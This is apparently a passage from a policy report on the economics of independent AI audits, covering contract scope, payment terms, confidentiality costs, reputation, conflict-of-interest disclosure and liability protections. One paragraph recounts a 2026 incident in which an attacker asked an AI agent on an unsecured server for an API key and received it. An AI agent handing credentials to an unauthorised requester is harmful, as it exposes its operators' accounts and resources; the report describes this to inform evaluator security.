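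Testing only the finished model also leaves out everything that happened earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluation work, though the attack did happen during an internal test.

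An evaluator should agree on access before it agrees on which questions it will answer. If it promises to determine whether a model can hack a bank and then receives only AL1 access for a week, it can honestly report only whether it found a way to make the model do so.

### What readers assume

Unclear scope also increases an evaluator's exposure to lawsuits. Suppose an evaluator signs a contract to "assess the model's cyber risk". The developer provides some of the access late, so they agree by email to drop the tests on industrial equipment. The developer then announces that an independent evaluator has assessed the model's cyber risk. A water company buys the model, which damages its pumps.

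The water company could say that it reasonably believed the assessment covered equipment like its own. The developer could point to the broad wording of the contract and say that the evaluator never finished the job. The evaluator would have to defend itself with an email that the water company never saw.

A contract that lists specific tests would help the evaluator defend against both claims, for the same reason that Dow Chemical's limited role protected it in the breast-implant case. But the list protects the evaluator only if someone updates it when the work changes and if the published report includes the final version.

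Readers can also misunderstand a test that the evaluator did perform. OpenAI distinguishes between tests of what a model can do at its best, tests of how well safeguards work, and comparisons between models. In a fair comparison, the evaluator gives every model the same tools and budget. A hacker with better tools might get much more out of one of those models, so a customer who treats the comparison as an upper limit on what the model can do could badly underestimate the danger.

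OpenAI recommends that a report identify the kind of claim being tested, the exact system and safeguards, the tools, the budget and the checks for misleading results. If performance was still improving when the test stopped, the evaluator should call the result a lower bound. This is good advice for limiting liability as well as for science, although the developer's confidentiality rules may prevent the evaluator from publishing some of these details.

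The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also notes that a review of a company's safety argument applies to a particular moment and may become inaccurate as the system changes. Reviewers who see only documents learn how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. An evaluator that reviewed only documents should say so near its conclusion, where a customer is likely to read it.

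### The cost of holding secrets

An evaluator has to protect a developer's secrets before, during and after an audit. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show they can handle sensitive material before developers share it, so a new firm has to spend money on security before it knows whether it will win any work.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see its answers. These researchers work on a separate secret copy of METR's code. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even saying that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something.

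METR also restricts which programs can run on its computers, monitors logins, and has outside experts test its security at least once a year. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside accountant examines whether an organisation's security controls are suitable on a particular date.

These precautions did not stop two incidents in 2026. METR (2026) reported on August 31 that a researcher had run AI agents on a personal cloud server in March. A flaw in an AI-written app disabled the login without anyone noticing. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with a model developer, got it, and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000.

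METR didn't lose that money, because the developer had given it the usage for free. This also helps explain why the theft lasted so long. METR had no bill to check and couldn't set a spending limit on the key, and its normal work involves large and erratic usage.

In May, attackers who apparently wanted access to frontier models tried to break into METR's systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model data. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

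METR responded by hiring a security lead, planning to recruit a full-time security engineer, and buying more help from its security consultants. It gave no total cost. Suppose an evaluator's security costs $1.2 million a year. An evaluator that performs three audits a year must recover $400,000 of that from each, which is most of the $500,000 left over from the audit in the earlier worked example, while one that performs 12 must recover only $100,000 from each.

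An attack can also interrupt an audit. After the warning in May, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A commercial evaluator that did this during an audit might miss its deadline, even though it had protected the client's secrets.

Evaluators' costs may fall somewhat if they can test models without holding so much sensitive material. In August 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini using a method that kept Google from seeing the questions and AVERI from seeing the model's inner workings. Special hardware let each side check which program was running. But Google remained part of the system the testers had to trust, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The method also suits a fixed set of questions better than an investigation that needs interviews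 and internal documents.

### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

A contract can assign the cost of these changes to either the developer or the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator agrees to a four-month audit for a fixed fee of $2 million and expects to spend $1.5 million, or $375,000 a month. If the developer delays the model by a month and the team has to wait, the evaluator's profit falls from $500,000 to $125,000. If the delay lasts two months, the evaluator loses $250,000.

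Under a cost-reimbursing contract, the developer would pay for the extra months, usually with an agreed profit on top. The evaluator would bear less financial risk but have less reason to save money. If better planning cut the cost by $100,000, the evaluator would keep the saving under a fixed fee but pass it on to the developer under cost reimbursement.

*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) presents a theoretical model, based on private construction, of how a buyer chooses between paying a fixed price and reimbursing the builder's costs. Before choosing, the buyer decides how much to spend on a detailed design. A better design makes later changes less likely.

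A fixed price encourages the builder to keep costs down but makes changes difficult. The builder knows more than the buyer about what a change will cost, so the two may haggle or fail to agree on a change that would benefit both. Reimbursement makes changes easier because the buyer pays the cost. In the model, simple projects should have detailed designs and fixed prices, while complex projects should have less complete designs and reimbursed costs.

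By this reasoning, a fixed price would suit an evaluator that runs an agreed list of questions on a finished model, and reimbursement would suit a team that chooses its next tests based on what it finds. But someone paying for a house will live in it and wants the builder to fix any problems, whereas an AI developer may be happy if an evaluator never runs an additional test that could embarrass the developer. Reimbursement would also let the developer question whether each new line of inquiry was a necessary expense.

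*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) measured the cost of contract changes by examining bids for roughly 800 highway paving contracts in California from 1999 to 2005. Contractors bid a price for each unit of work, such as a tonne of asphalt, and the state's engineers estimated how many units each job would need. The final payments show how far the actual work differed from those estimates.

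If contractors expected the state to pay the full cost of later changes, they would have no reason to raise their original bids because of them. If they expected to profit from changes, competition should push those bids down. The economists used a statistical model of competitive bidding to separate contractors' ordinary costs and profits from the cost of adapting to changes, such as disrupted schedules and payment disputes.

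They estimated that these adaptation costs made up 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, more than the profit contractors earned from market power and private information. At the same rate, a $2 million AI audit would include $150,000 to $280,000 for adapting to changes, on top of the cost of the extra work itself.

The figure for an AI audit could well be higher, because road builders have done similar jobs many times and evaluators have not. The estimate also depends on the assumption that contractors could roughly predict the changes. It comes from firms that chose to bid, so it doesn't measure how many stayed away because they expected trouble. It does show that a buyer pays more under an unclear contract even if nothing goes wrong on its project, because bidders raise their prices in advance.

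### Conditions on payment

Whether an evaluator finds a payment arrangement acceptable depends on who pays, how much, when, and on what condition. These factors are easy to confuse. For example, Anthropic's direct payment to Accenture raises a question about who pays, but its effect also depends on whether Accenture would get the same amount after a critical report.

The worst condition a developer can place on payment is a favourable result. Suppose the developer in the example will pay the $2 million only if the evaluator concludes that the model is safe. The evaluator spends $1.5 million on the audit, so it makes $500,000 if it calls the model safe and loses the full $1.5 million if it reports a serious flaw. Readers would learn little from a favourable report, because the evaluator would be paid $2 million more for writing one, whatever it found.

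Accountants have banned this arrangement in financial audits. Under US Securities and Exchange Commission rules, an accountant is not independent if it provides any service to an audit client for a contingent fee. A fee is contingent if whether or how much the client pays depends on a particular finding or result.

It seems reasonable for payment to depend on the client accepting the report, since the client needs some way to reject incomplete work. But if the contract doesn't say what counts as complete, a developer that dislikes a conclusion can withhold payment while it asks for more evidence, another draft or softer wording. An evaluator that has run out of cash may agree to changes it would otherwise refuse.

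Unclear scope and late payment make each other worse. If the contract only asks for a "thorough assessment", the developer can nearly always claim that the work is unfinished. That claim is harder to make when the contract lists ten tests and the evaluator delivers ten results. A safer condition for payment would be delivery of the agreed tests and a report that describes them, whatever the report concludes.

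An unpaid bill can weaken an evaluator's independence. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, overdue fees can threaten an auditor's independence and may amount to a loan to the client. An evaluator owed $2 million, for example, has a direct interest in the developer staying solvent and on good terms with it.

### How much cash an audit needs

In the four-month example, the evaluator spends $375,000 a month. Under one contract, it bills $500,000 at the end of each month and the developer pays 30 days later. Under the other, the developer pays the whole $2 million after it accepts the final report. The table shows how much of its own money the evaluator has spent by the end of each month, before any payment due that day arrives.

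| End of month | Total spent | Shortfall with monthly invoices | Shortfall with payment after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $375,000 | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| 2 | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 3 | $1.125 million | $625,000 | $1.125 million |
| 4 | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 5 | $1.5 million | None | $1.5 million until the developer pays |

The evaluator needs $750,000 of reserves under the first contract and $1.5 million under the second, although the fee, cost and profit are the same. An evaluator with $1 million in the bank could accept only the first. Raising the fee to $3 million wouldn't let it accept the second, because the money would still arrive too late to pay its staff.

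Monthly payment also reduces the developer's influence over the report. Once the developer has paid the first three invoices, it can withhold only $500,000 instead of $2 million.

The evaluator needs more cash if the developer is slow to accept the report. Suppose the developer takes two months to accept it and another month to pay, and the team has meanwhile started an identical job on the same terms. By the time the first fee arrives, the evaluator has spent $1.5 million on the first job and $1.125 million on the second, so it needs $2.625 million to cover both.

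A firm that can borrow would find this annoying but manageable. At 10% annual interest, financing the first job through a three-month delay would cost about $62,500, or an eighth of that job's profit. A large group like Accenture could probably borrow for less. A new evaluator with no assets and one client might not find a lender, so late payment can exclude small firms from work they would profit from.

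*The Employment Effects of Faster Payment* (Barrot and Nanda, 2020) examines a 2011 change in which the US government began paying its small contractors within about 15 days instead of 30. Companies that benefited increased their employment, which suggests that waiting for payment had limited their hiring.

But some of this hiring left other local employers with fewer workers. Where unemployment was low, the total number of jobs hardly grew. The same could easily happen with AI evaluators, since very few people can do the work. Faster payment might let one evaluator hire from another without increasing the number of audits the field can perform.

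Barrot and Nanda measured employment rather than bids. *Governments' Late Payments and Firms' Survival* (Conti and colleagues, 2021) found that an EU directive pushing public bodies to pay sooner helped firms survive in industries that sold more to governments. Late payment can therefore reduce the number of possible bidders by putting some out of business, but neither study shows how many healthy firms decline to bid because they expect to be paid late. No known study has measured this for AI audits.

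### Working without a fee

Some evaluators avoid these payment problems by not charging. According to CNBC, METR accepted no money from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, and two employees and a contractor did the work. Anthropic said in September that METR and other non-profits planned to try out parts of embedded evaluation with their own funds.

The main reason for an evaluator to refuse a developer's fee is to stay independent. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". An evaluator that charges no fee can publish a critical report without worrying about whether the developer will pay. Donors may also fund the audit in advance, so the evaluator doesn't have to finance it.

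A donor-funded evaluator doesn't automatically receive more money when an audit takes more work than planned. Suppose donors give an evaluator $6 million a year. It can perform four audits at $1.5 million each, but only three if delays and additional tests raise the cost to $2 million each. A commercial evaluator might be able to charge for the additional work, while the donor-funded one has to cancel an audit, do less on each, or raise more money.

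A developer also has less reason to provide documents quickly when the evaluators' work is free to it. A month's delay is expensive for a developer that pays $375,000 a month for a team, but costs it almost nothing if donors pay.

Refusing fees doesn't remove every financial tie to the developers either, because METR still gets free model access from them. The attacker in the March theft used about $600,000 worth of access in three weeks, which gives some idea of how valuable it can be. A developer could make METR's work much more expensive by ending free access, although METR could still pay to examine public models. METR also showed its account of the security incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes after their comments.

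Donors may care most about catastrophic risks and be less willing to fund routine checks of privacy or fraud. They may also object to paying for audits that the law requires. From 2028, a donor could reasonably ask why a charity should pay for an audit that Illinois law requires a large developer to obtain.

Donor funding therefore explains why METR can accept terms that a commercial firm might refuse, but it would be hard to extend to every evaluator because METR's donors chose to support METR in particular. The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding as an unsolved problem and says the field can't reach the depth and scale it needs without clear economic models. Pooled funds might give evaluators a steady income and independence from the developer, but someone would still have to decide how much to pay when an audit takes longer than planned.

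## Reputation as a reason to accept or refuse

An evaluator that charges no fee can still gain from an audit. Access to a frontier developer's internal data makes new research possible, and a well-known report can attract staff, donors and later contracts. In the formula for accepting an audit, these benefits are part of V, the effect on future business. V can also be negative, because an evaluator that misses a danger, suppresses a finding or hides a payment can lose staff, donors and contracts.

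Nobody appears to have measured these gains. SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), and METR's funding grew quickly in 2026. But both may have grown because more people were worried about AI, rather than because of any particular audit.

### How an evaluator can lose its good name

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. A model could therefore pass a well-designed test and cause a disaster a month later. The public might blame the evaluator even if no competent tester would have predicted the disaster.

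An evaluator can lose credibility even when its findings are correct if it appears captured, meaning that readers think it serves the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several ways this can happen. An evaluator may depend on regular contracts from one company, or its staff may own shares in that company or later take jobs there. Readers who know about such a tie have good reason to discount a favourable report.

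An evaluator's reputation can also suffer when people conclude more from a narrow test than it supports. After its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic, METR had to explain in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It called the tests informal pilots and said it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. If one of those models had caused a disaster, people could have blamed METR for an audit it had not done.

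A harsh report may improve an evaluator's standing with readers but end the developer's cooperation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party evaluation, and that developers' policies often discouraged it. METR's experience is more encouraging, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access after METR's critical review. But METR is unusually well known, so excluding it would have attracted attention, whereas a developer could stop inviting a small university group without anyone noticing.

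Protecting against one of these risks can make another worse. Suppose an evaluator finds that a safety filter misses 8% of dangerous requests, and the developer asks it to leave out the figure. If the evaluator agrees and someone leaks the figure, the evaluator looks beholden to the developer. If it refuses, the developer may hire someone else next time. An evaluator that expects this dispute might decline the audit, even with a full indemnity.

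### Arthur Andersen after Enron

The best-known example of an auditor losing its reputation is Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after publishing misleading accounts for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

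Andersen's customers then abandoned it, as Scholl notes. In March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. A jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Reputation was probably only one of the reasons clients left. They needed an auditor that could legally sign their next accounts, and the criminal charge made it doubtful that Andersen could. Andersen had also survived earlier scandals. In 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of the rubbish collection company Waste Management, and most of its clients stayed.

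Share prices can also show a loss of reputation. If investors stopped trusting Andersen, they should have paid less for the shares of other companies it audited. In January 2002, Andersen admitted that it had shredded a large number of documents. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, compared the audited companies' share returns after this admission with the returns they would have expected from movements in the whole market.

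Over three days, the shares of Andersen's clients other than Enron did roughly 2% worse than expected. Shares of companies audited by its Houston office, which had audited Enron, did even worse. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of Andersen's audits.

Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) disagreed, arguing that other news at the time, together with the industries Andersen's clients were in, could explain the fall in those clients' share prices. The fall could also have a legal explanation. Investors who buy shares in an audited company get a chance to sue the auditor if the accounts are wrong. Once Andersen looked likely to go bankrupt, that chance was worth less, so share prices could have fallen even if investors thought Andersen's audits were as good as ever.

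### Auditors with little to fear from lawsuits

A German accounting scandal helps separate the effect of reputation from that of the risk of being sued, because German law gives auditors a lot of protection from shareholders' lawsuits. ComROAD, which sold vehicle navigation technology, had invented almost all the revenue it reported for 2000, and its auditor, KPMG, had approved the accounts.

Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, studied the share prices of KPMG's other German clients as the scandal became public. The shares fell about 3% more than expected around the main events, and fell further at companies that probably had a greater need for a high-quality audit. The number of clients that dropped KPMG also rose that year. Shareholders had little prospect of recovering money from KPMG even before the scandal, so losing that prospect can't explain much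 of the fall.

In a similar case in Japan, ChuoAoyama, then one of the country's largest audit firms and an affiliate of PwC, had approved the accounts of Kanebo, a cosmetics company whose managers committed a huge accounting fraud. In May 2006 the financial regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend its audit work for two months. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) examined which clients left the firm, in a country where lawsuits against auditors played essentially no role.

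About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left after the suspension. Larger companies were more likely to leave, as were companies whose value depended more on future growth. This fits the reputation explanation, because outsiders find a growing company's prospects harder to judge and so need a trustworthy auditor more. But the suspension also caused practical problems for clients, and some may have left to avoid them. The firm changed its name to Misuzu and closed in 2007 after another accounting scandal.

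A failed audit could badly damage an AI evaluator even if a state gave it complete immunity from liability. The comparison with accounting firms isn't exact, because their clients pay them to reassure investors, whereas METR's donors pay it to find dangers. Donors might forgive METR more readily for an honest mistake than for hiding something.

### Why the rating agencies kept their customers

Reputation did much less to discipline the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had spent decades building their reputations, yet they gave top ratings to large numbers of bad mortgage investments. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

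As Scholl pointed out, banks could take their business to a more lenient agency. The agencies also made similar mistakes at the same time, so investors had no large agency with a clean record. Many financial regulations depended on ratings, so people had to keep using ratings even after they stopped trusting them. Andersen's clients, by contrast, could choose from four other large firms that had not audited Enron.

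Timing mattered too. A company whose auditor is discredited suffers while it is still trying to raise money, so it has a reason to switch. By contrast, a bank that had sold its mortgage investments before the ratings proved wrong could leave the loss to the buyers.

The agency's sources of income may also have weakened the effect of reputation. In a theoretical model, *Rating the Raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. Suppose an agency earns $90 million from other work and $10 million from mortgage ratings. It would be foolish to risk the $90 million by inflating the mortgage ratings. If the figures are reversed, strict ratings could cost the agency most of its income immediately, while inflated ones might not hurt it for years.

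AI evaluation has features of both markets. Developers choose their evaluators, as banks chose rating agencies, and have very few to choose from. If the evaluators all used the same inadequate tests, they might all be wrong together. Scholl also thinks some AI customers might prefer developers that do the minimum to comply, because minimal compliance would suggest to them that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

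On the other hand, a developer can't sell a model and forget about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its November reports. A company in that position has a reason to want an evaluator whom investors trust, though it may lose that reason if the evaluator reports something investors don't want to hear.

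Some evaluation companies present their experts' reputations as a safeguard. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* claims that capture is harder when experts have spent decades building public reputations. This is plausible for individuals, but Forum AI is advertising its own service, and the rating agencies' reputations did not prevent their capture.

### The FrontierMath dispute

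AI evaluation has already had a smaller scandal about independence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

OpenAI paid for the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement. A contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. More than 60 people had contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. One reader in the LessWrong thread, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, called the arrangement "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest".

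Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement earlier. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a more complicated account. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to make its involvement public, and asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November 2024. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so Epoch could have avoided part of the dispute without OpenAI's permission.

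None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it ran its own test. Epoch was preparing 50 problems for that test. OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions, which would make cheating harder, though OpenAI could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them.

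In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released publicly and scored it at about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, so the lower score didn't prove the original figure false. But readers who already knew about the hidden funding had more reason to distrust that figure.

After the dispute, OpenAI commissioned more problems from Epoch, whereas Andersen lost its clients after the accounting scandals. OpenAI had no reason to leave an organisation accused of being too close to it. The dispute instead damaged Epoch's relationship with its contributors and readers, and Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part.

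An evaluator that looks only at whether developers keep hiring it could therefore miss damage to its reputation. It should also be wary of a contract that lets the developer decide when to disclose a payment. Epoch accepted such a clause and then had to explain it, although OpenAI was the one that wanted the secrecy.

### AEF-1 and independence policies

Evaluators have since tried to agree on what they should disclose. The voluntary standard AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits it to Conrad Stosz and colleagues and dates its first version to December 2025. Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, since Stosz works at Transluce and the other writers include staff of METR and SecureBio.

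Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes, for example, whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. METR used AEF-1 in a report in May 2026, and Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

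In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has serious gaps. Bak-Coleman points out that the employment question covers only people who work for a developer now, so it misses someone who left last month or hopes to join next month. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

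His most striking example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct because the evaluator didn't yet work there, and METR disclosed the job discussions in the same report. Still, a reader who checked only that answer would have missed a fairly important conflict of interest.

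Bak-Coleman also criticises how AEF-1 treats competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the rule against control by the developer being evaluated would not prevent the arrangement. American heart associations are stricter about their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a company that makes a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

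These gaps matter because a completed checklist can make an evaluation look more independent than it is. They would be fairly easy to fix, for instance by adding a question about jobs and consulting in the past four years and any current job offers. The developer's control over future access is a harder problem. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to return next year, but readers still can't tell whether this hope made its report more favorable.

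Some evaluators promise more than the checklist requires. METR says it will reduce conflicts of interest where possible and, in its reports on companies, disclose any that remain. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter researchers and evaluators signed in September, says an embedded evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

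Faculty's owner, Accenture, might not meet the letter's condition on other business, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools. That depends on how much money is involved, which neither company has published.

The right to disclose limits on access also protects an evaluator. In its heavily redacted November report, METR could still publish a table listing the important evidence and whether METR could discuss it. METR also admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, according to a German version of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

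METR could therefore show that it wasn't hiding the gaps. But this also made its reputation matter more, because readers who can't check the evidence behind a heavily redacted report have little to rely on besides their trust in the evaluator. If METR's conclusion later proves wrong, it can't defend itself by citing the redacted evidence unless Anthropic agrees.

### Non-profits and accounting firms

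The same failed audit would affect a small non-profit and a large accounting firm very differently. Suppose the non-profit receives $10 million a year from donors and loses half of it after missing a serious danger. Suppose also that the accounting firm earns $5 billion a year in fees, a fifth of which is profit, and loses 1% of its business. The table shows what each would lose in a year.

| | Lost income | Lost profit | What happens next |
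|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | $5 million | Not applicable | May have to dismiss half its staff |
| Accounting firm | $50 million | $10 million | Continues with 99% of its business |

The accounting firm loses more money, so it may be more likely to refuse the work. If the audit would earn it a $500,000 profit, the firm should accept only if it thinks the chance of such a failure is below 5%. If the lost clients stayed away for five years, the limit would fall to 1%. These figures leave out the cost of lawsuits.

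A non-profit evaluator might accept a higher chance of failure, because it exists to do audits and its donors want it to do them. But it has no other business to fall back on, and it needs the developer to give it access. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can more easily bear losing one over a harsh report.

Outside income helps keep an evaluator honest only if it comes from other customers. In the rating-agency model, this income gives the agency something to lose if it is dishonest. Andersen's outside income included $27 million a year from Enron itself, which gave it another reason to keep Enron happy. A large consulting group that audits a developer and also sells the developer's products could be in the same position, however many other clients it has.

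Evaluators can limit some of these pressures in their contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating staff so they don't become too familiar with the company they examine, and warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could damage the evaluators' credibility. Rotation is easier for a firm with thousands of auditors than for a small organisation like METR.

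### Reputation and legal liability

The German and Japanese cases suggest that reputation has its own effect but can't fully replace liability. The neighbour injured in the chemical plant accident would get nothing from the evaluator's loss of donors. An evaluator that planned to close soon, or that few people had heard of, would also have little reputation to lose.

Reputation deters mistakes only if people find out about them. Investors learned about Andersen's work because Enron collapsed and prosecutors investigated, and a regulator publicly punished ChuoAoyama. An AI evaluator's worst mistake might remain in a confidential report for years. A lawsuit could reveal it, so removing all liability might also weaken the effect of reputation.

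A lawsuit can also damage an evaluator's reputation before a court decides anything. Insurance would not normally replace the income lost if donors or clients leave in the meantime.

A small evaluator with too few assets to pay a large legal judgment has less to fear from liability, but concern for its reputation partly makes up for this. If missing a danger would end its access and its funding, it still has a reason to be careful, and perhaps to refuse the audit.

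A liability cap or a safe harbor would remove only some of an evaluator's reasons to decline. An evaluator that worries about bankruptcy might accept once the developer agrees to pay its legal costs. One that worries about putting its name on a four-day test, or on a report whose main evidence the developer can remove, would need more time to test or better publication rights.

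## How contract and tender design change who bids

A developer or government that buys an audit decides who bears many of these risks when it writes the contract, and its choices affect which firms will bid. Requiring $10 million of insurance may keep out a small evaluator, while a large firm is more likely to object to unlimited liability.

### The worked example with a cap or an indemnity

In the earlier example, an audit leaves a firm $500,000 before legal costs, with a 5% chance of spending $1.5 million on its defence and a 1% chance of a $200 million judgment. Suppose now that half of each risk comes from the developer and half from outsiders, such as the injured neighbour. The evaluator could get any of these protections:

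- a cap that limits the developer's own claim to the $2 million fee;
- a developer indemnity that pays for outsiders' claims, including the evaluator's lawyers;
- a government indemnity that pays whatever an outsider wins above $5 million.

The table shows the average result for the same two firms as before.

| Terms | Firm with $2 billion | Evaluator with $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Loses $1.575 million | Gains $375,000 |
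| Cap only | Loses $585,000 | Gains $390,000 |
| Cap and a developer indemnity that always pays | Gains $452,500 | Gains $452,500 |
| Cap and a developer indemnity with a 20% chance of not paying | Gains $245,000 | Gains $440,000 |
| Cap and a government indemnity | Gains $390,000 | Gains $390,000 |

For the large firm, the cap reduces the expected cost of the developer's claims from $1 million to $10,000, but outsiders' claims still cost it $1 million on average, so it declines. The cap changes very little for the small evaluator. It also costs the developer little there, because the developer could never have collected more than $5 million from that evaluator.

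A developer indemnity persuades the large firm to accept, but it is worth only what the developer can pay. The large firm should accept if it thinks the chance of non-payment is below about 44%. That chance is probably highest when the evaluator most needs the money, since a disaster that produces a $200 million judgment against the evaluator could produce much larger ones against the developer. An evaluator could ask the developer to put money in escrow or provide a bank guarantee. It should also check that the indemnity continues after the contract ends and covers legal bills as they arrive.

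Developer indemnities can also compromise independence. An evaluator whose legal defence depends on the developer's money has a reason not to tell a court that the developer hid something. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long considered an accountant not to be independent if an audit client indemnifies it against the accountant's own negligence. That rule doesn't bind an AI evaluator unless it also audits a listed company's accounts, but a large accounting firm might hesitate to accept an indemnity from a developer when it must refuse one from its audit clients.

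The government indemnity leaves both firms with the same average result because each can lose at most $5 million to an outsider. It changes the large firm's decision but helps the small evaluator no more than the cap did. The victim would benefit most, since they could otherwise collect at most $5 million of a $200 million judgment against the small evaluator. The indemnity would cost taxpayers an average of $975,000 per audit, nearly half the fee, unless the government charged for it. British ministers accepted a similar open-ended risk for external wall assessors.

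A legislature could instead give evaluators immunity for good-faith work. This would cost taxpayers nothing directly, but the neighbour could then sue only the developer. Immunity might also save the evaluator less than it seems to, because an evaluator that has to prove its good faith at trial still pays for the trial.

Under the US SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security decides how much liability insurance a seller of approved anti-terrorism products or services must hold, and the seller's liability for an act of terrorism can't exceed that amount. The department can't require more insurance than the seller can reasonably buy without distorting its prices. A similar law for AI evaluators would limit claims by outsiders, which no contract with the developer can do, and would still leave victims some money. But if insurers would sell an evaluator only $5 million of cover,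 everyone injured in an accident would have to share that amount, plus whatever they could recover from the developer.

### Paying for scope and delay

A buyer can reduce uncertainty about the size of the job by paying for a short scoping phase before agreeing on a price. Suppose an audit is equally likely to cost $1.2 million or $2.4 million, depending on how good the developer's records are. A cautious evaluator that wants a $200,000 profit would have to bid $2.6 million. If the developer first pays $100,000 for two weeks of scoping, the evaluator can look at the records and then bid $1.4 million or $2.6 million. The developer then pays $2.1 million on average, including the scoping, without exposing the evaluator to a large loss.

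Scoping also lets the evaluator learn how quickly the developer answers requests, which might have prevented part of Apollo's dispute with OpenAI. However, an evaluator already inside the company may exaggerate the remaining work at the developer's expense. A written scoping report that other evaluators could use to prepare bids would help. There is also a risk to the public, because the developer could read the proposed questions and then drop the audit. The contract should let the evaluator say publicly if this happens.

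A contract can combine a fixed price for the main work with a daily rate for follow-up. For example, it could pay $1.6 million for ten agreed tests and set aside another $400,000 for follow-up days. The evaluator would decide when to use those days, and the developer would keep any unspent money. This would attract small evaluators that can't afford an overrun. It would also give them a reason to find something to follow up, so they should report how they spent the time.

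Earlier payment also lets smaller firms bid. In the four-month example, the evaluator needed $750,000 of its own money if it invoiced monthly, and $1.5 million if the developer paid after accepting the report. If the developer paid $500,000 at the start and the remaining $1.5 million in four monthly instalments, each 30 days after its invoice, the evaluator would need only $250,000.

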